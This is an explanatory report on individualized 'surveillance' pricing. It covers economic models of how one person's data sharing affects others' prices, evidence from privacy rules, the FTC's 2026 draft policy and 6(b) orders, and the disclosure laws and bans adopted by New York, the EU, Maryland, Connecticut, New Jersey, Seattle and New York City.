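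Competition makes refusing safer. In another of their examples, two sellers stand at opposite ends of a street of length 2, walking costs 1 per unit of distance, and everyone has to buy from one of them. With no disclosure, both charge 2. If buyers can choose which sellers see their location, those near the middle show both sellers, who undercut each other. A buyer near one end shows only the distant seller, which cuts its price to 0. The nearby seller correctly infers from the silence that the buyer lives close, but it can charge only 1 because the buyer could go to the distant seller instead. This protection depends on telling one seller and not the other. If the nearby seller could buy the location from a data broker, a buyer at the very end of the street would pay 2 again.

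A high price for anonymous buyers also leads more buyers to share their data. In *The Source of Data Value* (2026), buyers on a similar street weigh the loss of privacy against the price they expect to pay if they stay anonymous. When the street has length 1, the product is worth 0.95 to everyone before accounting for the walk, and the privacy cost is 0.1, 40 percent of buyers share if they expect an anonymous price of 0.50, and 60 percent share if they expect 0.70.

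### Why a refusal protects so little

The models so far concern what a seller can infer when a person withholds data, while *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) examines what it can infer from other people's data. In this model, a data company pays people for their data and sells it to a producer, which uses it to set prices. Because people's tastes are partly shared, each person's data helps predict what everyone else likes.

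Suppose willingness to pay averages 10 dollars, with a standard deviation of 4 and a correlation of 0.5 between any two people. Each person buys one unit less for every extra dollar in price, and the product costs nothing to make. The producer's best price is then half of the willingness to pay it predicts, or 5 dollars if it has no data. Now nine people share their data and a tenth person refuses. If the nine people's willingness to pay averages 14 dollars, the producer predicts 13.60 for the tenth (assuming normal distributions) and charges 6.80. If it averages 6, the producer predicts 6.40 and charges 3.20. The refuser's average price doesn't change, but the refuser loses on average, because the price tends to be high when they want to buy most.

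When everyone accepts the data company's offer, the company has to pay each person only for the extra loss from joining the rest. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same example.

| People in the market | What the data are worth to the producer | Each person's loss from better-informed prices | Part of the loss a person could avoid by refusing, which is also the payment | Total paid to everyone |
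|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6 | $4.50 | $3.00 | $6 |
| 10 | $22 | $3.30 | $0.60 | $6 |
| 100 | $202 | $3.03 | $0.06 | $6 |

In a market of 100 people, refusing to share data reduces a person's $3.03 loss by 6 cents, so the company can buy that person's data for 6 cents.

These figures are for anonymized data. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan show that, when people look alike before the company collects their data, it earns more by anonymizing the data, because it saves more on payments to them than it loses on the sale to the producer. The producer then charges everyone one price, which moves with overall demand. Bergemann and his coauthors offer this as one reason individualized prices are rarer than people expected. The result also means anonymizing data doesn't remove the harm.

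Other people's data doesn't always harm those who refuse to share theirs, because people who are unsure whether a new gadget suits them can learn from it, and this can outweigh the effect on the price. The correlation of 0.5 is an invented figure, and Shiller's estimates for Netflix suggest that a seller who knows only a refuser's demographics may predict badly.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) considers people who value privacy differently. Suppose a platform would gain 100 dollars from knowing all about each of two very similar people, one of whom values privacy at 50 dollars and the other at 300. The first is willing to sell, and the sale also exposes the second, who then has little privacy left to protect and sells for almost nothing. The second sale in turn exposes the first person, who then also gains almost nothing by withholding data. The platform gains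 about 200 dollars, while the two people lose about 350 dollars' worth of privacy and receive almost nothing.

Even an imperfect correlation between people's traits drives the price down. If two people each value privacy at 100 dollars and their traits have a correlation of 0.9, the formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues give a price of 50 dollars for one person's data and 44 dollars in total for both people's. Low prices for data are therefore poor evidence that people don't care about privacy. The resigned shoppers that Turow and colleagues found may be fairly accurate about how little refusing achieves. However, Acemoglu and colleagues assume a value for lost privacy, while Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan derive it from the prices people later pay.

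### What happened when people opted out

Privacy laws and Apple's limits on tracking have let many people refuse at once. In 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began requiring companies to get consent for much of their tracking. Aridor, Che and Salz (2022), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, found that an online travel company then observed 12.5 percent fewer consumers. It could track the remaining ones for longer, and they were worth more on average to advertisers. In this case, refusals affected the value of people who still shared their data, probably because privacy-conscious people had been deleting their cookies and repeatedly appearing as new visitors. The study measured the value of advertising, so it can't show whether anybody paid more for a trip.

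After Apple began requiring apps to ask before tracking people in April 2021, the share of American Apple users whom advertisers could track fell from about 73 percent to 18 percent, according to 9to5Mac. App prices rose only slightly. PPC Land reported on a four-year study in which the average price rose from about 55 to 56 cents, and from $4.87 to $4.96 among apps that charged at some point. These were posted prices, so people who allowed tracking paid them too. Kesler's *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization* found that the change brought back some paid apps and encouraged in-app payments, but that the short-run effects were small.

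Loans are a closer case, because lenders do set individual rates, although mostly according to risk. Nam's *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing* studies a German online lender that let applicants share their bank records. Applicants with lower credit scores were more likely to share. Those who shared got more approvals and lower rates, and they were also less likely to default. A lender that notices this has a reason to be warier of applicants who don't share. He, Huang and Zhou's *Open Banking: Credit Market Competition When Borrowers Own the Data* shows in theory that voluntary sharing can leave all borrowers worse off, because lenders draw conclusions from who signs up.

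*Privacy Regulation and Fintech Lending* found that after California's privacy law took effect in 2020, giving people more control over their data, online lenders' rates fell relative to other lenders' rates. Rates also varied more among online lenders' borrowers, and these lenders rejected more applicants. The working-paper version attributes this to people becoming more willing to share data, which helped online lenders individualize rates. The results compare types of lender, not sharers with refusers, though they could fit a market in which sharers gain and others lose. Other lenders' rates may also have risen. Gupta, McGowan and Ongena (2023) estimated that the cost of complying with the same law made the average prime mortgage $4,350 more expensive.

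The theory is well developed, but none of these studies measured what refusers paid before and after other people began to share. Measuring this would be hard, partly because refusing often doesn't stop companies from collecting data. *Opted Out, Yet Tracked* (2022), an audit of online advertising, found that in many cases companies kept collecting and sharing people's data after they had opted out.

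### What one person's consent can cover

Even if the buyer at 6 gives informed, free and specific consent, the buyer at 10 still pays 2 more as a result, without having been asked. The supermarket can't fix this by improving the wording of its request, because the person who pays more isn't the one reading it. The buyer at 6 has authority to consent only for themselves.

One objection is that all market prices depend on other buyers. If the buyer at 6 moved away or lost interest in films, the seller's best single price for the remaining four would also be 8. The buyers at 10 and 8 would lose just as much, and hardly anyone would say the seller needed their permission to charge it. People change one another's prices all the time by having children, changing jobs or going vegetarian.

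This reply is a good answer to the claim that refusers have a right to their old price. It is weaker when the seller uses the refusal itself against them. If the buyer at 6 moves away, everyone left faces the same new price. In the data case, the seller charges 8 only to people who refused and 3 to those who didn't, so the higher price is partly a penalty for refusing. The reply is weakest when the seller uses a model trained on sharers to estimate what a particular refuser would pay, because refusing was supposed to prevent that estimate.

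### Possible remedies

A ban on using personal data to set prices would return the film's price to 6. The refusers would regain 4, the sharers would lose 4, and the buyers at 4 and 3 would go without the film again. The seller would lose 7. A ban on individualized prices wouldn't prevent the harm in Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan's model, where the producer charges everyone the same price but sets it using pooled data.

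If people bargained over their data together, they could ask for compensation for the whole loss. In the market of a hundred people, they would want at least 303 dollars, but the data are worth only 202 dollars to the producer, so there would be no sale. Nearly everyone would have to join, because if just five people sold their data separately, the producer could learn five-sixths of what it could learn about the rest from any number of other people's records. A group could more easily bargain over which proofs buyers show, for example by insisting on the film card that stops at 4.

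One way to protect people who refuse to share their data is to limit what can be predicted about them from other people's data. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a trusted intermediary hold everyone's data and remove from the sharers' records whatever would help predict the refusers. In their model, this always leaves society at least as well off as shutting down the data market. But the intermediary needs the refusers' data to know what to remove, so people would have to hand over their records to keep them private. The paper also suggests a simpler right, which would let people refuse the use of other people's data in the services and advertisements they receive.

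*The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) models a firm that passes one customer's record to another seller, which changes the prices that similar customers pay. The people harmed most are those whom the new information only just pushes into a higher price. Even so, requiring consent gives better results in the model than leaving firms unregulated or requiring them to minimize the data they hold.

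Neither the go-between nor the simpler right would stop a seller from using the refusal itself as information. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, refusing reveals nothing about a person's tastes, but in the film example the seller can learn all it needs from a refusal. A law could require sellers to charge refusers no more than sharers. The film seller would then do best by charging everyone 6, so for these five buyers the rule would have the same effect as a ban.

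## Disclosure rules and official inquiries

Several regulators have started by letting sellers individualize prices as long as they tell the buyer, rather than banning the practice. New York State and the European Union already have such rules. In August 2026 the FTC proposed treating undisclosed individualized pricing as a likely violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices.

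### When the FTC considers silence illegal

Section 5 doesn't mention personal data or prices, so the FTC had to argue from its general wording. Under the agency's usual test, an omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably and the truth would probably have affected what the customer did.

Suppose a website sells printer ink to most visitors for 40 dollars but shows one visitor 46 because of that person's purchase records. The visitor reasonably assumes that 46 is the price for everyone. The FTC would probably call the seller's silence deceptive, even though the seller told no lie, because a visitor who knew about the lower price could have opened a private browsing window, gone to a shop with uniform prices, or decided not to buy. The agency also objects to sellers who let customers mistake a surcharge for a reward, for example by implying that a price reflects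 past loyalty when it reflects signs of a high income.

This argument depends on what shoppers expect. The FTC leaves out insurance and credit because people know those prices depend on who they are. If retailers individualized prices openly for long enough, shoppers would stop expecting uniform prices, and retailers would no longer mislead them by saying nothing. Airfares are a harder case than ink, since most travellers know the person in the next seat may have paid a different fare. To win such a case, the FTC might have to prove that travellers don't expect their own records to affect the fare.

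The law offers weaker support for punishing sellers' silence than for punishing their lies. The FTC cites a 1965 Supreme Court decision, but the passage it quotes concerns sellers who falsely claim that a product normally costs more. The passage still helps the FTC in one way, because the Court considered such a claim deceptive even if the buyer got good value.

The FTC also argues that a hidden individualized price can be unfair. An unfair practice must cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. The ink buyer loses only 6 dollars, but the agency has long counted a small loss to many people as substantial. The buyer can't avoid a surcharge they don't know about. The FTC says that sellers could provide any benefits without concealing anything.

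Because of that last step, the FTC doesn't have to decide whether individualized pricing is good for buyers overall, a question that Dubé and Misra and others found hard to settle. It only has to compare hidden individualized prices with open ones. But some of the benefits may depend on secrecy. The supermarket that showed members both prices, for example, could no longer charge its keenest members extra to pay for other members' discounts.

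In a footnote, the FTC declines to say whether some individualized prices are unfair even when the seller discloses everything. The answer would probably depend on whether the buyer can buy elsewhere. A buyer who reads about the 6-dollar surcharge can order ink from another site, but someone who needs a prescription tonight in a town with one pharmacy can't avoid a surcharge even if it is disclosed.

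### What the FTC wants in a notice

The FTC wants sellers to disclose clearly that a price is personalized, on what basis, and using what types of data. Telling shoppers only that they have a "specially selected" price would probably mislead them. In 1937 the Supreme Court sided with the FTC against a company that falsely told customers they had been specially selected to receive free books.

The FTC gives an example of a notice that would probably be enough, which tells customers that the seller estimated their willingness to pay from earlier purchases through the same account. Most privacy policies disclose less than this. Such a notice would have told the parent who paid 30 dollars for infant formula what the shop had inferred and how it used that inference, neither of which the parent knew.

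The FTC compares its proposal to credit law. A lender that charges more because of a credit report has to tell the borrower, who can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. The proposal gives shoppers no right to see or correct the records behind a price. If a shop wrongly believed a customer was wealthy, the customer could learn that the shop had estimated their willingness to pay, but not what the estimate was.

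The agency also warns sellers that they may break the law if they don't sufficiently verify that people consented to the collection of their data for individualized pricing. A shop that buys profiles from a data broker therefore can't assume that the broker obtained consent. Wolff, Libin and colleagues (2026), in *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing*, point out that a consent requirement could go beyond current privacy law if it covered information that isn't sensitive. The FTC's citation leaves room for that doubt. It cites an opinion by Ferguson about companies that sold people's precise locations, and a court might accept the rule for location data but resist it for grocery receipts.

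Wolff and colleagues note that even a final version of the statement would create no new legal duties. The FTC would still have to prove in each case that a seller had broken an existing law, and it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. The statement would, however, give companies a clear warning of which cases the agency intends to bring.

### Comments on the proposal

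The FTC published the draft by a vote of 2 to 0. It set a September 18 deadline for comments, then extended it to September 25 and later to November 21, according to ABC News (2026). The agency had not issued a final version by early December.

Consumer groups mostly welcomed the draft and asked the FTC to go further. Consumer Reports called it encouraging, and a month later launched a petition, *You shouldn’t be charged more based on who you are* (2026), which argues that Section 5 already lets the FTC ban the practice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and four other groups made the same argument in a formal comment. They wrote that a notice "does not lower the price charged" and "does not return the data collected". They asked the FTC to withdraw its claim that it lacks the power to prohibit individualized pricing, and to consider a ban under Section 18 of the FTC Act, which lets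 the agency write binding rules. The Center for American Progress's *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) asks the agency to limit how businesses use personal data and give consumers more control.

Industry groups thought the draft already went too far. MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026) reports that NetChoice, which represents technology companies, asked the FTC to withdraw it for lack of evidence of "a widespread problem warranting economy-wide enforcement policy". The FTC acknowledges that the evidence is thin. But the agency doesn't need to find a widespread problem before explaining how it reads the law, because a deceptive price is illegal even if only one shop charges it.

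NetChoice's point is much stronger against EPIC's proposal. Before the FTC can propose a rule under Section 18, it must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent. A complete ban would also cover cases in which many buyers gain, such as ZipRecruiter's, where many customers would have paid less than the best uniform price. The FTC could more easily defend a narrow rule, such as one against charging people more because they are ill. Either rule would let the agency seek fines for a first violation.

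Advertising groups complained that the draft would cause "confusion and uncertainty", according to MediaPost's *FTC Personalized Pricing Disclosure Too Vague, Ad Industry Says* (2026). Sellers could reasonably be confused about location. The FTC accepts that prices vary between regions with taxes, regulations and market conditions, but objects to retailers charging website visitors more when they are inside the store. Truth in Advertising's *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026) mentions a journalist who found hotel booking sites charging San Francisco residents more than travellers from elsewhere, sometimes by 500 dollars a night. The booking sites might call that a regional price, but a guest would probably see it as a price based on where they live, since the room is in the same place whoever books it.

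### The orders to nine companies

On October 28, 2026, the FTC opened a study that could supply some of the missing evidence. It sent orders to airlines (Delta, United and JetBlue), ride-hailing companies (Uber and Lyft), delivery companies (DoorDash and Instacart) and retailers (Walmart and Target). It issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

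The FTC wants to know whether two people pay different prices for the same thing because of personal data or membership in a loyalty program. Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* that companies that use gig workers must also hand over the "inputs, tools and procedures" with which they adjust workers' pay and customers' prices. The FTC suspects that some of these companies set a driver's pay according to the driver's phone use and the offers the driver has accepted before. That would be individualized pricing applied to pay, with the company estimating the least a worker will accept.

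The companies have 45 days from receiving the orders, so the first answers are due around December 12. If a company doesn't comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to compel it.

The FTC can use these orders to get records that outsiders couldn't. Uber drivers could show what they earned on a trip but not whether another passenger would have paid a different fare, and Uber has both figures. Instacart and Target gave different accounts of who set the prices in the Consumer Reports tests, and the FTC can now compare their documents. The FTC could also test the denials that Delta and JetBlue repeated in October. If Delta lists every input to its fares, the FTC can see whether they include details of a traveller's device, even if Delta doesn't call those details personal data. Walmart's chief executive said in September that the retailer doesn't set prices using income, shopping history or willingness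 to pay.

A list of inputs would not be enough, though, because a company can use the same input for different purposes. British insurers used a customer's age both to estimate risk and to set the margin, and a company could likewise use a loyalty number to apply an advertised discount or to estimate how high a price the member would accept. Maryland's regulators could see what Allstate's plan would do because they had figures for every customer, and the FTC would need similarly detailed records.

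The FTC has set no public timetable for the results of its new study, according to *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026). It often publishes a report after such a study, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC to Study Surveillance Pricing*, but it is not required to. Ferguson closed the study that the agency began in 2024 and said he would not release its full findings. The FTC now says it learned nothing from that study about actual pricing decisions, because it had questioned the firms that sell pricing tools. The new study covers only nine companies, all of which set prices. Amazon and the hotel booking sites are not among them.

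### Questions from Congress and the Transportation Department

On March 5, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, sent letters to the booking companies Expedia and Booking Holdings, and to Instacart, Uber and Lyft.

Six months later, the House Oversight Committee (2026) described its progress in a letter to Ferguson. It said several of the companies own patents on technology that tracks customers' behavior, including demographic information and shopping history, and that customers often can't tell whether their data affect a price. Many companies never use what they patent, and the committee named no company that had charged an individualized price. The letter cites a 2023 news article about Uber as its example.

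Comer supported the FTC's draft and asked for a briefing on when the agency would finish it and whether it had any open investigations into individualized pricing. Airlines have a separate regulator, the Department of Transportation, and in 2025 Secretary Sean Duffy warned that it would investigate any carrier that based seat prices on a passenger's income or identity, according to Truth in Advertising.

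### New York's one sentence

New York passed its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act without waiting for evidence of how common individualized pricing was. The act has been in force since November 2025, according to Skadden's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). It requires sellers to disclose, in the same fixed words, when an algorithm set a price using the customer's personal data. Its definition of personal data includes information that a seller could link to a particular device, so an airline that used a traveller's phone model to set a fare would have trouble arguing that it had used no personal data.

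The act exempts ride companies that use location only to calculate a fare, insurers and financial institutions that other laws already regulate, and sellers that offer existing subscribers less than their contract price. The state's attorney general enforces the act and must first send the seller a letter demanding that it stop. If the seller doesn't, she can ask a court for an injunction and penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. In 2026 the attorney general, Letitia James, demanded answers from Instacart about its algorithmic pricing.

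The National Retail Federation sued in July 2025, before the law took effect, arguing that New York was violating the First Amendment by forcing shops to publish an ominous and misleading message about what were often discounts. American courts generally let states require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell if the requirement serves a reasonable purpose and isn't too burdensome. In October 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff found that New York's notice met this test and dismissed the case. The state was still requiring the notice in September 2026, according to Truth in Advertising.

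The retailers had a reasonable objection about discounts. A shop that emails a customer a personal coupon for 5 dollars off must print the same disclosure as a shop that secretly adds 5 dollars to the price, and shoppers may take it as a warning in both cases. But a rule that covered only surcharges would be easy to avoid, since a shop could raise its list price and call every lower price a discount.

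### The European Union's duty

Since May 2022, an amendment to the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell consumers before they buy if the price was personalised "on the basis of automated decision-making". The rule doesn't cover ordinary dynamic pricing or purchases in physical shops. The notice need not explain why the price was personalised or list the data used, although the GDPR separately requires companies to tell people what they use their data for, typically in a privacy policy.

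| | FTC's draft | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that personal data affected the price | Yes | Yes | Says the price was personalized |
| Gives the basis | Yes | No | No |
| Lists the types of data | Yes | No | No |
| Gives the price other people pay | Not listed | No | No |
| Applies in physical shops | Yes | Yes | No |
| Status in December 2026 | Draft | In force | In force |

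There is little evidence of how well sellers comply. The most informative case involves the dating app Tinder. In March 2024 the European Commission announced that an investigation led by the Swedish and Dutch consumer authorities had found Tinder charging individualized prices without telling its users. Tinder had used automated methods to identify people who weren't interested in its premium service at the standard rate, and offered them discounts. It promised to tell users that the discounts were personalized and why they received them, which is more than the directive requires.

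The Tinder case shows that a large company ignored the duty for some time after it took effect, and that regulators can get a company to comply once they find a violation. It doesn't show how many others are hiding individualized prices. A European shop with no notice may be complying because it charges everyone the same, as most sites in the Commission's 2018 study appeared to. To measure compliance, researchers would have to audit prices on sites without notices and deal with the difficulties of using fake accounts.

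### What a buyer can do with a notice

The most direct use of a notice is to prompt buyers to look elsewhere, and how much that helps depends on what information the notice includes. Suppose checking other shops takes 4 dollars' worth of time, and those shops charge the usual price, which the buyer doesn't know. A buyer who sees no notice assumes everyone pays the same and has no reason to look. A buyer who learns only that the price is individualized might think a surcharge and a discount of the same size equally likely. Looking then saves half the surcharge on average, so it is worthwhile only if the surcharge could be more than 8 dollars. A buyer who also sees the usual price will leave over any surcharge above 4 dollars.

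| What the buyer learns | Largest surcharge the seller can add without losing the buyer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Up to the most the buyer would pay |
| That the price is individualized | 8 dollars |
| That the price is individualized, and the usual price | 4 dollars |

So even New York's one-sentence notice could restrain sellers, and in this example, adding the usual price would restrain them about twice as much. None of the three rules expressly requires sellers to show the usual price. The example also assumes that buyers read the notice, but most participants in the OECD's experiment couldn't remember seeing one.

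Buyers who know which data the seller used may also be able to stop supplying it. A private browsing window helps if the seller relied on cookies, but not if it relied on purchases made through an account the buyer must use to order. New York's notice doesn't let buyers tell these cases apart.

A notice does little for people with no alternative. Truth in Advertising illustrates this with one of the FTC's examples, a ride company that charges more to take someone to a medical facility. A passenger with chest pains will still pay the fare after reading that it reflects a suspected emergency.

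The notice might help that passenger indirectly, if the company would rather charge the normal fare than print the reason for the higher one. Publicity has had this kind of effect before, when Instacart ended its price tests within weeks of the Consumer Reports study, although it said the tests used no personal data. The pressure would be strongest under the FTC's draft, because sellers would have to state the basis for the price. Under New York's law, the ride company could print the same sentence as a shop handing out coupons, and that sentence becomes less embarrassing as more sellers print it.

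Notices also miss some of the people who lose from individualized pricing. When three of the five film buyers shared their data, the seller cut their price to 3 and raised the price for the other two from 6 to 8. Under New York's law, the three who pay 3 would see the notice, but the two who pay 8 might not, because the seller could say it had used none of their personal data.

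## Bans, exempted discounts and rights to refuse

A seller that posts the required notice may still charge the individualized price. In 2026, Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Seattle banned some of these prices, and New York City's council voted to do so. Most attempts to ban them failed. By August, lawmakers had introduced more than 100 state and federal bills on data-driven pricing that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026).

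### What the five bans cover

| | Maryland | Connecticut | New Jersey | Seattle | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Food stores of at least 15,000 square feet, and food delivery services | Retailers and delivery services | Anyone selling groceries | Grocers with at least 20 locations | Most businesses |
| Products | Food exempt from sales tax | Physical and digital goods | Food and household supplies | Groceries | Goods and services |
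| Data | Anything linkable to a person | Personal data collected through technology | Anything linkable to a person | Data about a particular consumer | Personal data used by an algorithm |
| Prices | Higher prices for one person | Prices customized for a person or group | Any difference between people or groups | Any difference between people | Any difference between people |
| Main exemptions | Loyalty programs, subscriptions, temporary promotions, consent | Loyalty programs, group discounts, offers to win or keep customers | Loyalty and group discounts on public, uniform terms | Loyalty programs and group discounts | "Bona fide" discounts, some credit and insurance |
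| Start | October 1, 2026 | July 1, 2027 | August 1, 2027 | September 1, 2027 | Awaiting the mayor in early December 2026 |

Maryland's ban is the only one in force and also the narrowest. The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) covers only food exempt from sales tax, so a supermarket can still individualize the price of shampoo. New Jersey's law also covers shampoo, cleaning products and pet food. Maryland forbids only higher prices, and only for "a single consumer". An earlier draft also covered groups of consumers, but lawmakers removed them, the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*. Consumer Reports warned that a store could therefore set a price for a very narrow group, such as people over 70 who live alone with no competing store nearby.

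Connecticut's ban covers all kinds of retailers but not airlines, hotels or ride companies. Those businesses must instead tell online customers "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", unless the price is a discount or what the act calls a bona fide market price. New Jersey also bars stores from installing new electronic shelf labels for a year from February 2027 while a state agency studies them. A shelf label shows everyone the same price, so the pause alone does little to limit individualized pricing.

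Only New York City's bill would ban individualized prices for rides and hotel rooms. According to Smalley, the council cited a whistleblower who said a large ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. The bill passed 44 to 5, and in early December intro.nyc's tracking page, *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026), still listed it as awaiting the mayor's signature. Mayor Zohran Mamdani had praised the bill, which becomes law under city rules if he does nothing for 30 days.

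The penalties differ as much as the coverage. Maryland can fine a seller up to $10,000 for a violation and $25,000 for a repeat, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). But the attorney general must first warn the seller, who avoids the fine by fixing the violation within 45 days. A supermarket that expects to get caught only once risks little more than the cost of changing its software. The attorney general's office said it needed another lawyer and a technologist to enforce the law, which would cost about $325,000 a year. The legislature's analysts assumed a smaller cost because nobody knew how many complaints would come in.

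Shoppers can sue under New Jersey's law but not under Maryland's or Connecticut's. A New Jersey court may triple their damages, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear how a court would calculate the loss. If a shopper paid $15 for coffee that others bought for $12, the loss might be $3, or $9 tripled. Few people would sue over that alone, even if they could find out what others had paid. The state can also fine the seller up to $10,000 for a first offense and $20,000 for later ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting 'Surveillance' Pricing for Groceries* (2026).

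Kim (2026) reports in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* that New York City could fine companies up to $1,000 per transaction. A chain that individualized prices on 10,000 orders could be fined up to $10 million. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which would enforce the law, had asked the council to let shoppers sue as well. The bill's summary mentions only enforcement by the department.

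### One coupon under five laws

Suppose a large supermarket chain's app lists a bag of coffee at $15. The chain's software predicts that one shopper is about to switch to a rival and sends only that shopper a code for $3 off. The chain doesn't publish how it chooses who gets a code. Alternatively, the chain could announce on its website that any loyalty member who hasn't ordered for 60 days gets $3 off.

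| | Private coupon with no published rule | Member discount with a published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Allowed | Allowed |
| Connecticut | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| New Jersey | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Seattle | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed |
| New York City | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed |

Maryland allows the private coupon because it lowers a price, and the law also exempts promotions meant to keep existing customers.

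Connecticut also exempts offers meant to keep a customer, but the conditions are less clear. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the first of several acts the state passed in 2026 required stores to prominently post the discount and its terms, which would have ruled out a private code. A later act replaced that one. In its *Statement on the signing of Connecticut's surveillance pricing bill into law*, Consumer Reports asked legislators to make public disclosure a condition of the discount exemptions, which suggests that the final version doesn't always require it.

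New Jersey bans lower prices for individuals as well as higher ones, unless the lower price fits an exemption. To be exempt, a discount must be a genuine reduction from a recent regular price, with public conditions that apply to everyone in a broad group or to every member of a loyalty program. The private coupon does not qualify, but the 60-day rule probably does, even though the store has to use personal data to apply it.

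Seattle's ordinance permits conventional loyalty programs and broadly available group discounts, according to the law firm Wiley's *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity* (2026). A discount code sent to a single shopper is neither of these. New York City's bill exempts discounts that are "legitimate and transparent", in the council's words, so a code may not qualify if the chain doesn't disclose how it chose the shopper.

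The people who didn't get the coupon may have a better case in Maryland than the table suggests. Suppose the software never sends codes to people who buy kosher food because it has learned that they have few other places to shop. Maryland separately forbids large food stores from using data that reveal a protected characteristic, such as religion, if doing so denies someone an advantage that others get. The exemptions for loyalty programs and consent apply to the rules on higher prices, not to this one.

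### The loyalty exemption

All five laws leave room for loyalty programs. Legislators have good reasons to keep them legal, since a member price that everyone can claim is a group discount, and many shoppers like these programs. A bill that threatened them would face stronger opposition from retailers. But it is hard to write an exemption that protects the member price on a shelf tag without also protecting a different price for each member.

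Maryland's exemption covers any price offered through a loyalty or membership program that anyone may join. Consumer Reports calls this a loophole because the exemption applies even if the member's price is higher. A store that sold only to members, as warehouse clubs do, could apparently set a different price for each member without breaking the law.

Its other main objection is that the law forbids a "higher" price without saying higher than what. A store can raise its list price first and then send coupons to everyone except the customers it wants to charge more. Consumer Reports thinks businesses may read Connecticut's law the same way. In New Jersey, the store would have to show that the raised price had recently been its regular price and that the coupons followed a public rule.

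Retailers say rules this strict would cost shoppers money. The Business Council of New York State (2026) gave the example of a shopper who leaves an item in an online cart and later gets an offer of 10 percent off. It said the draft of New York State's bill that it was opposing would make this offer illegal. The Partnership for New York City's *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* made the same complaint about the city's bill as introduced, and added the example of restaurants' "we miss you" offers to people who have stopped coming. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to NYC Int. 891* (2026) argued that such discounts make groceries more affordable, and that different rules in each city would cause confusion.

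Supporters of the bans usually reply that a shop can still offer the discount if it publishes the rule. That is true of the 60-day offer, but publishing the rule would undermine the cart discount. If a shop announces that anyone who leaves coffee in the cart for a week gets 10 percent off, regular customers will start doing so. The shop could then no longer tell which customers would buy only at the lower price. Many shops would therefore drop the discount, and those customers would lose out.

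Whether shoppers as a whole lose depends on what happens to the ordinary price. In the film example, a ban would do only harm if the seller had offered the lower price to just the buyers at 4 and 3, but it would help the two keenest buyers if the buyer at 6 had also been offered it. The retailers' examples describe the person who gets the coupon and leave out the price everyone else pays. GeekWire's *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores* reports that experts disagree on whether the city's ban would save shoppers money.

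### Colorado, California and New York State

On June 2, 2026, Governor Jared Polis vetoed Colorado's bill on individualized prices and wages, partly because of the argument about discounts. *Surveillance Pricing Legislation Gains Momentum as States Wrap Up 2026 Sessions* (2026), from ICSC, a trade association for the shopping-center industry, quotes his two main reasons. He objected that the bill would capture "any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount" when it should have defined and targeted unethical conduct. He also wrote that "many Coloradans won't get discounts" if he signed it.

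Legislators could meet the first objection with a tighter definition. The second is harder to meet without repeating Maryland's mistake of leaving nearly every discount legal. New Jersey's test of a recent regular price is a better answer, but it still rules out private coupons, which may be the discounts Polis had in mind.

California's bill, AB 2564, came closer to passing. The Assembly approved it 42 to 21 in May, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026). By July, the Senate had amended it to remove the civil penalties and clarify that a discounted price wasn't surveillance pricing. The Senate passed it 22 to 14 on August 31, the last day of the session, but the Assembly had to approve the changes by midnight and never voted on them. Consumer Watchdog blamed "small business fear mongering" in *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies*. The California Retailers Association said it hoped to begin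 next year with the areas of agreement, as Novak (2026) reported in *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*. A similar bill had stalled on the Senate floor in 2025, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would replace the state's notice requirement with a ban. Governor Kathy Hochul hadn't signed it by mid-November. The final version allows some individualized discounts. In certain cases a seller could base them on a customer's history with that seller, but only under disclosed and uniform rules. The private coffee coupon would probably be illegal. Courts could fine a seller up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following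 year, and Smalley reported that advocates feared Hochul would use this power to weaken the act.

### Laws that limit the data

The California Consumer Privacy Act can still limit individualized pricing. A business may use personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context of collection. Estimating a shopper's income from a delivery address probably breaks this rule. If the shopper joins a loyalty program that promises "offers based on what you buy", the shop has a much better case for sending a coffee coupon. Because the law restricts uses that shoppers wouldn't expect, a seller can make a use easier to justify by describing it in advance.

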